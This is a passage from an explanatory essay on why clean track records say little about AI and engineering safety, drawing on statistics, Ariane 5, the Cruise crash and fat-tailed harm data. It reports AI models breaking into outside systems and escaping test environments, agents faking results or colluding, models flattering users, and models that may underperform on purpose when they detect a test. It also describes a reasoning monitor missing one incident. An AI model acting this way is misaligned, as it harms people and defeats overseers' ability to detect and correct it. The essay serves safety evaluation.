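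After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is much better evidence than the earlier record, but it doesn't establish that no other incident exists. If the four known incidents are treated as planted test cases, finding all four gives a 95 percent lower bound of only 47 percent on the probability that the search would detect such an incident. The uncertainty is larger than this bound suggests, because the staff who designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

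Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the systems around it were simulated, and the monitor classified its actions as harmless on that basis. The probability of detecting failures accompanied by this kind of reasoning could be far lower than the 67 percent that two catches out of three might suggest.

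A developer can also notice an incident but misunderstand it. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. If someone had used the July account to log the break-ins as faulty test equipment, the incident register would have shown no alignment failures, meaning cases where a model does not behave as its developers intend.

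### From "very low" to "low"

In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, to "low". In a later document on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic said the change reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". According to the blogger thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report's individual claims would still support "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" out of caution.

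thezvi agreed with the higher rating but objected to the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, since Anthropic had missed the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. "So, are you sure you would notice?" The objection is strong, though it applies more to the monitoring of the past than to the monitoring Anthropic has now. By the end of August Anthropic had installed a program that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, and it had extended its reviews to most other internal work by AI agents.

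None of the incidents was the kind of catastrophe that the ratings concern. Anthropic found no sign that the Claude models had goals beyond their exercises, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's models did work together, but they too were mainly trying to get answers to a test. The February claim that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goals may therefore be correct. Anthropic had reported at the time that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission, such as sending emails, but judged such failures unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

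The break-ins do more to weaken the claim that Anthropic would have seen warning signs. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems shortly before the rating, and Anthropic took about seven months to find out. Anthropic also admitted in its September assessment that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic was right to raise the rating, because the record was less clean than it had believed. Nobody can check whether raising it one step was enough, because Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low".

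### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and it released its first models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons.

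In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated that risk "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its protections. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want such weapons, so the added danger may have been small. But the absence of alerts from that filter was not evidence that those chats were safe, because the filter wasn't running and had zero probability of detecting anything. Sending a few harmless test prompts through each route to the model, and checking that the filter reacted, could have exposed the gap within days.

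### What reporting laws would add

Axios reported that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed break-ins by its models during testing. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents and has access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

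Two American states have made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws can improve the last step of detection, when news of a failure reaches people outside the team that found it, because a company that knows of a serious incident will have to tell the state. California also protects employees who come forward. Over time, officials could compare incidents across companies, which no single developer can do.

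The laws will help less with failures that nobody has noticed. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The law requires large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require them to plant test failures. It also doesn't require them to report how many trials they monitored, which officials would need to calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents.

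California's law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The four Claude break-ins would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them. Even if the January break-in had qualified, the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic found it in August, long after the February rating and METR's review.

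## Checking whether the record carries over to new versions and wider use

Even when staff notice every failure, a clean record covers only the kinds of inputs the system received. Suppose an evaluator gives a chatbot 1,000 independent prompts, all in English, and sees no harmful answers. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. But the chatbot gives harmful answers to half of all requests in Portuguese, which make up a fifth of the requests it receives after release. Its failure rate in use is therefore at least 10 percent, more than thirty times the bound. The evaluator calculated the bound correctly, but it applied only to English prompts, and testing more of them would not have revealed the problem.

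Kaur points out that, in general, a system can pass a test and then fail almost every time in use if the requests that cause failures are rare enough in the test and common enough in use. A test with no failures therefore sets no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption about how the test relates to use. One such assumption is that each kind of request fails equally often in both settings and that no kind is more than, say, five times as common in use as in the test. The upper bound on the failure rate in use is then five times the bound from the test, or 1.5 percent in this example. The Portuguese requests violate that assumption because the test included none.

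Kaur also measured how much public safety tests differ from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests) with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The result was nearly the same whether Kaur compared vocabulary or used a neural network to compare meaning. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't produce a sample of real use.

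Most ordinary queries are harmless, so a list of harmful requests is unlikely to resemble them. Distance in wording doesn't show whether a model fails more or less often on the real queries. The measurement also doesn't compare the benchmarks with what attackers type, which the benchmarks were designed to resemble and may resemble closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow this comparison, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

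### Ariane 5 and the record of Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance unit ran practically the same software as the unit on Ariane 4, which had never failed in this way. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a step that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not reach that limit while this part of the software was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit.

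The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required after any error. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

No number of Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the fault, and the rocket's clean record may have helped to preserve it. The function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and Lions presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. The engineers had identified seven numbers that might cause this kind of error but protected only four. They left out the other three, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

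That belief was easy to check. Lions found that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned flight would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's requirements, so its supplier never tested it on that path. The simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the unit. Lions saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

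### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers have formal rules for relying on a component's history. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows them to treat some existing components as "proven in use". In guidance on software, IEC (2000), the body that publishes the standard, let engineers add up operating experience from several sites only if:

- the software version is identical to the one with the record,
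- the mix of inputs is similar, and
- an effective system exists for reporting failures.

The amount of experience needed follows the rule of three, under which showing with 95 percent confidence that software fails less than once in N hours takes about 3N hours without a failure. For software that runs continuously, the guidance sets the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest of four safety levels and 3 billion for the highest, both at 95 percent confidence. Ariane 5's guidance software would nearly have met the condition on versions, but its inputs were too different from those on Ariane 4.

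Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that a record carries over only if the mix of inputs is identical, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave this mode out. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those from earlier use. The software's surroundings can matter too. In one assessment, a developer was sure that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

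*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how much a change in use can raise the failure rate. A supplier has half a million failure-free hours from 100 temperature sensors, more than the 300,000 needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. These sensors met extreme heat only in emergencies, after which the plant shut down and the software restarted. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day. The heat triggers several errors at once, and without a restart they fill a small area of memory. The sensor there fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as the target allows. It was always within its specification, and an assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar", a phrase in the standard's 2010 edition that Ladkin criticises.

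The strict condition, that future inputs match past ones exactly, is hard to demonstrate. Ladkin and Littlewood admit that they cannot see how anyone could do so in practice for an operating system. If engineers insisted on it, they could hardly ever use a record. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, the standard instead requires a claim to rest on analysis and testing as well if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and lists records of every software revision among the minimum evidence. IEC (2016) provides for such claims about existing software only at the two lower safety levels. A third edition of the standard, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects in early 2027, will revise the guidance again.

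Language models can't easily meet these conditions. Ladkin's supplier could repair the faulty part of the sensor's software without changing the core, which it had verified separately. A developer who retrains a language model may change any of its weights, and has no separate core to leave unchanged. Ladkin and Littlewood also require each run to start from a known state, which rules out a chatbot that carries memories from one conversation to the next.

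### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

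A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model. The flattery was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days, so a small sample should have contained plenty of it. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the A/B test relied on signs of approval, which flattery tends to raise. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal for the update.

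Earlier evidence was also less relevant to this release for two reasons. First, OpenAI had tested the update's changes separately and found each beneficial, but its early assessment was that they may have caused the flattery in combination. Second, OpenAI was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year before. A flattering answer may do far more damage in a conversation about stopping medication than in one about a recipe.

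OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to test for flattery before release and to let such problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it doesn't give the size of the A/B test or the scores, so outsiders can't calculate what the test should have caught.

### A billion queries

Wider use can cause failures even when the system, the users and the requests all stay the same. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries:

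| Queries | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million queries, a developer who tests 100,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Over a billion queries, that chance falls to about 1 in 10^434. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At two queries each, they would send a billion a week.

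For a behaviour to have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring even once in a billion queries, its rate has to be below about 1 in 20 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 58 billion queries without an occurrence, so a developer would need to forecast the rate of rare behaviour some other way. That target is far too strict for most failures. A thousand rude answers in a billion may be tolerable, but not a thousand sets of working instructions for a weapon. The developer therefore has to decide how many failures to allow across total use and calculate the required rate from that number.

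In practice, growth rarely leaves everything else the same. New users bring other languages, purposes and attacks.

### Many attempts at one task

An AI agent that fails at a dangerous task can often try again, so evaluators also need to know how the risk adds up over repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that this depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

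A published test of two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, used a task with four milestones that an agent must pass in order. Each attempt was one try at one milestone, with the earlier milestones already completed. Each model made ten attempts at each milestone and failed all forty. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the results to ask how many such attempts an agent with this record could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

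| What a failure does | Attempts the record supports |
| --- | --- |
| Sends the agent back to the start | 169 |
| Leaves all earlier progress in place | 10 |

At that confidence level, forty failures don't rule out a success rate of 8.8 percent at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which at that rate has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. A run of four can begin at any of 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one run is at most 166 times that probability, or just under 1 percent. A longer computer-assisted proof shows that the chance stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of getting them is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts, 1.2 percent in 11, and more than 99.9 percent in 169.

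An evaluator who wrongly assumes that failures erase an agent's progress could therefore approve a campaign that is almost certain to succeed. Many real tasks are closer to the case where the agent keeps its progress. An agent that has rented a server or saved a working program usually still has it after the next step fails. Other tasks fall in between, with checkpoints at only some milestones.

Both limits also rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than it was in the test. The test can't be used to check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, and it can also fail if successes share a cause. Suppose the agent finds a trick that works at every milestone in 8.8 percent of campaigns, and otherwise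 always fails. Its success rate on a single fresh attempt is still 8.8 percent, but it completes all four milestones in four attempts 8.8 percent of the time, almost 1,500 times as often as if the attempts were independent. The same calculation also leaves out any route to the goal that skips a milestone.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, which a rocket's software can't do. This makes testing differ from use even when the test prompts exactly match real requests. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, which would make a dangerous ability look absent.

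A clean test record may mislead if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. In the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests, however, the belief that a target was simulated seems to have made behaviour worse. These incidents are too few to show how often models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do.

More trials of the same kind do little about this. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it would cause harm on one request in a hundred in real use. If it is dangerous, there is an 80 percent chance that it recognises this style of test and behaves perfectly throughout. An acceptable model always passes.

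| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| Before testing | 20% |
| 1,000 clean prompts, if the model could not recognise tests | 0.001% |
| 1,000 clean prompts | 16.7% |
| 1 million clean prompts | 16.7% |
| 1,000 clean prompts, and 1,000 more in a style it would recognise half the time | 9.1% |

The first thousand prompts nearly rule out a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test. Almost all the remaining risk comes from a dangerous model that does, and it would pass a million prompts too. Kaur reaches the same conclusion from information theory. If a model settles on one policy once it infers that it is being tested, the results can reveal no more than that policy does. Adding a different style of test helps more than adding prompts if a model that recognises the first style might not recognise the second. The 9.1 percent figure optimistically assumes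 that recognising one style is independent of recognising the other.

Trying the test on a model already known to be dangerous doesn't fully solve this. Kaur points out that the result overstates the test's power if the new model recognises tests better than the known dangerous one did.

### How much old evidence to keep

Developers need not discard a record whenever something changes. If they did, a robotaxi company would go back to zero miles with every update and might never have enough evidence to justify a safety repair. Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Models that share data and training methods probably share many strengths and faults, so if several of them never showed some flaw in wide use, the next one is less likely to have it. Anthropic's argument from its earlier models had this form. It is reasonable but limited, and it is weakest for failures that require a new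 ability, since models without that ability could not have failed that way.

A simple way to keep part of the evidence from a model's previous version is to count each of its trials as a fraction of a trial of the new version. Suppose the previous version completed a million independent conversations without a serious failure, and the new version has completed 1,000.

| Weight given to each old conversation | 95% upper bound for the new version |
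| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 333 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 50% | 1 in 167,000 |

The choice of weight changes the bound 500-fold, so a developer who picks one by intuition has in effect picked the answer.

To justify a weight, the developer would have to measure how much past updates changed failure rates. It could run successive versions on the same sample of real requests and count the failures that appeared only in the newer one. If the rate never rose more than threefold across many updates, the developer could defensibly multiply the old upper bound by three. This method can only measure failures common enough to count, so it assumes that rare ones change in a similar way. To account for a change in users, the developer would need the share of each kind of request before and after the change, and the failure rate on each kind. To account for evaluation awareness, it would need to compare how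 often the same misbehaviour occurs in tests and in closely monitored real use.

Weighting the old conversations also can't account for an update that introduces a completely new fault, as the GPT-4o update did, because those conversations contain no evidence about it. The relevant trials are the updates. If twenty updates have introduced no serious new fault, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the next update will introduce one is 14 percent.

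Gradual change is also less reassuring over a long series of updates. If each update at most doubles the failure rate, ten updates could raise it about a thousandfold, even though no comparison between consecutive versions would look alarming. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with the one that was in use when the long record was built up.

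## Estimating harm when rare events cause most of it

Even if a failure rate carries over perfectly to new users, it measures how often failures happen, not how much harm they do. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from the most advanced AI systems, separates the two using a standard insurance model in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each does a random amount of damage. Expected harm depends on both the rate and the mean damage, and a long record can accurately establish how often events happen while leaving the mean damage almost unknown.

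Suppose every failure of one AI system costs $10,000. Failures of a second system cost $1,000 each, except that one in a million costs $100 billion. After 1,000 failures of each, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the second system will appear to do a tenth as much damage as the first. But its mean cost per failure is about $101,000, about ten times that of the first.

### Pareto tails and thin tails

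Most real harms come in many sizes, not two. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who used it to describe incomes. If m is the smallest harm anyone counts, the chance that an event does more harm than x is:

P(harm > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent, a, determines how quickly large events become rare. An event ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare when a is 3, but only 13 times as rare when a is 1.1. A distribution has a Pareto tail if its large events follow this formula, whatever the small ones do. Its mean is:

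mean = m × a/(a − 1), if a is greater than 1

With an exponent of 3, the mean is 1.5 times the smallest harm, and with an exponent of 1.1 it is 11 times. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as the record grows to include larger and larger events.

A distribution of harm has a fat tail if rare, very large events make up much of the total. To see how much a record can miss, start with the share of expected harm that comes from events larger than x, which is (m/x)^(a − 1) for a Pareto distribution. The largest of n events is typically about the size that one event in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^a equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/a). The share of expected harm from events larger than that is therefore:

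n^(−(a − 1)/a)

Adult height is a useful comparison because it has a thin tail. The height figures below assume a bell curve with a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10.

| Distribution | Share of the total above the largest of 20 | Share above the largest of 1,000 | Observations needed to cut the share to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult height | 6% | 0.1% | 11 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 14% | 1% | 32 |
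| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 37% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 76% | 53% | 100 billion |

With an exponent of 1.1, about three-quarters of the expected harm comes from events larger than any in a typical record of 20 incidents. With a record of 1,000 incidents, the share is still more than half.

The average of past incidents therefore usually understates the true mean. At an exponent of 1.1, about nine in ten records of 20 incidents have an average below the true mean, typically about a third of it. The average is still statistically unbiased, because the occasional record with a catastrophe overshoots by enough to offset the others. But a company that has just had a catastrophe is unlikely to cite its record as proof of safety, so the records that people cite are mostly ones that understate the mean.

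### Why more data help so slowly

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations approaches the true mean, if one exists, but doesn't guarantee how quickly. With thin tails, four times as much data halves the typical error. With a Pareto exponent a between 1 and 2, the typical error in large samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−(a − 1)/a), the same expression as the unseen share. Halving it takes eight times as much data at an exponent of 1.5 and 2,048 times as much at 1.1.

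Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, argues that researchers routinely ignore this. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes a measure, kappa, of how slowly averages converge at realistic sample sizes. Kappa is 0 for a bell curve, where averages converge fastest, and 1 for a distribution without a mean. Taleb considers confidence intervals based on the bell curve highly unreliable when kappa is above 0.15. For Pareto tails with exponents between 1 and 2, kappa approaches 2 minus the exponent in large samples, which is 0.9 for an exponent of 1.1.

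### The shadow mean

No real harm is infinite. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, dealt with harms that have such a ceiling but come nowhere near it in the data. Far below the ceiling, these harms look exactly like harms with an infinite mean. The true mean is finite, but the average of the record is a poor guide to it. Taleb and Cirillo call the mean that the data hide the "shadow" mean, and estimate it in four steps:

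1. Choose a ceiling, H, such as the world's population, and a lower threshold, L.
2. Replace each observation y with L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)). This moves the ceiling to infinity but hardly changes values far below it.
3. Fit a Pareto-type tail to the new values.
4. Convert the fitted tail back to the original scale, where nothing can exceed H, and calculate its mean.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied this to 565 wars and other mass killings since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. It scaled the deaths to the world population of 2015. Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, the tail exponent was about 0.63, so without a ceiling the mean would be infinite. With a ceiling of 7.2 billion deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths per conflict, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Raising the ceiling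 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

The exact ratio deserves little weight because it ranged from 1.85 to 2.88 depending on the threshold. Recalculating with the published tail estimates gives about 30 million instead of 36.9 million, and moving the estimate of the tail's shape by one standard error gives 21 to 42 million. All of these figures are still above the recorded average.

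In the same data, wars that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at that rate, a given 60-year period has about an even chance of containing none. Cirillo and Taleb therefore reject the 60 years without such a war as evidence that large wars have become less likely.

### Tails in nuclear accidents, cyber losses and AI incidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Over the same period, the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Someone who looked only at the median would have concluded that accidents were becoming less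 serious. Part of the fall in the median may reflect better reporting of small accidents. Wheatley and colleagues also raise the possibility that better controls suppressed moderate accidents while leaving more of the extreme ones.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that engineers' own analyses implied a fat tail with a finite mean and variance, whereas the accident record implied that both were infinite. Even a Pareto tail can be too optimistic. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest radiation releases were far bigger than the tail fitted to smaller releases would predict, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain point.

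Cyber losses have similar exponents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data a breach exposes. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, gives 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses, which come from errors, fraud and breakdowns. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses in most business sectors have tails heavy enough to make the mean infinite.

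The newest estimate comes from insurance claims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each affected several organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, because claims don't show the full economic loss. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large was only about 5.5 times as rare. They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once every 206 years, at a cost of up to roughly $200 billion. They conclude that a fat tail doesn't by itself make a risk unmanageable, because insurers have already coped with natural disasters on that scale.

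Nobody seems to have measured a comparable exponent for AI incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a database at MIT, but the database rates severity in ordered categories, which don't show how many times worse one incident was than another. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law, the pattern of a Pareto tail. However, the number of reports measures press attention, which may have little to do with harm.

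The remaining evidence is thinner. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96 percent of self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 had negligible or minor severity, and only three were "substantial", far too few to estimate a tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses are growing. If that is right, incident counts could fall while expected harm rises. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a model of AI catastrophes can be calibrated only by analogy with events such as cloud outages. An assessor who borrows the cyber exponent in this way is assuming, without measurement, that it holds for AI.

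### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A track record can miss whole kinds of failure as well as large failures. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary self-driving cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and each has completed a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
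| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

When there are many kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs improve the car by 1 percent. Koopman suspects that real roads are closer to this case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he adds that a dangerous situation can consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

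The two cars have the same failure rate, so the rate cannot show which case applies. A tally of the kinds can. The Good-Turing estimate, which the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised, is:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of failures observed

We can see why it works by considering one kind of failure that makes up a share p of all failures. The chance that it is absent from the first N failures and then appears next is p(1 − p)^N. The chance that it appears exactly once among N + 1 failures is N + 1 times as large, because its single appearance could be in any of N + 1 positions. If we add these chances up over all kinds, the chance that the next failure is new equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N + 1 failures, divided by N + 1. The number of kinds seen exactly once in the N observed failures is a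 close substitute for that expected number.

Each of Koopman's cars would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear only once, and the estimate would be 99 percent.

Real logs would probably fall between the two. Suppose a chatbot's developer has a log of 400 harmful answers. Reviewers sort them into 90 kinds, and 60 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next harmful answer is of a new kind is about 60/400, or 15 percent. Even if the developer perfectly fixed all 90 kinds, about 15 percent of the failures would therefore remain.

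The result depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into kinds, so the developer should set the categories before counting. The developer should also use failures from a period before the repairs. If engineers repair each kind as soon as it appears, every kind will appear only once and the estimate will be 100 percent, however few kinds remain. If the record contains no failures, reviewers could sort near misses instead. The estimate gives the share of failures that are of new kinds, not the share of harm, so the unseen 15 percent could include the worst failure.

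### Cruise's million miles

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had both problems in 2023. By February its cars had driven a million miles without anyone at the wheel, nearly all in San Francisco. Cruise reported that they had 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in the same city, 92 percent fewer collisions in which they were the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. It concluded that its cars "operate more safely on average than human-operated vehicles", though it acknowledged that the record was still gaining statistical power.

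The million miles included 36 collisions, enough to draw some conclusions about collisions in general, but only one led to a reported injury. In that collision, the other driver had been speeding towards a Cruise car as it turned left, and Cruise changed its software to prevent a repeat of what it called a "one-time event".

The next serious injury, on the evening of 2 October 2023, was of a different kind. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car would normally pull over.

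Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recounts that staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. The exact sequence was unusual, but Koopman points out that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, and that an attentive human driver would have checked what the car had hit before moving again.

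Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Cruise had a 90 to 99 percent chance of driving its first million miles without such a collision. It had driven at most 5 million driverless miles by late October, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024). All 950 copies of the driverless system had the fault, so a fleet driving a billion miles a year would have had 10 to 100 of these collisions annually.

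On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was over whether Cruise had shown officials the dragging. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shared the full video. Cruise halted its driverless fleet on 26 October.

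Nobody could have estimated the chance of such a crash, or the harm it would do, from 36 mostly minor collisions, and the repair after the earlier injury had no bearing on it. The crash doesn't refute the million-mile comparison, whose figures may all have been correct. One terrible injury, which began with a human driver's crash, also doesn't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, and some of the damage to the company came from how it dealt with regulators.

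### What a careful assessor can still conclude

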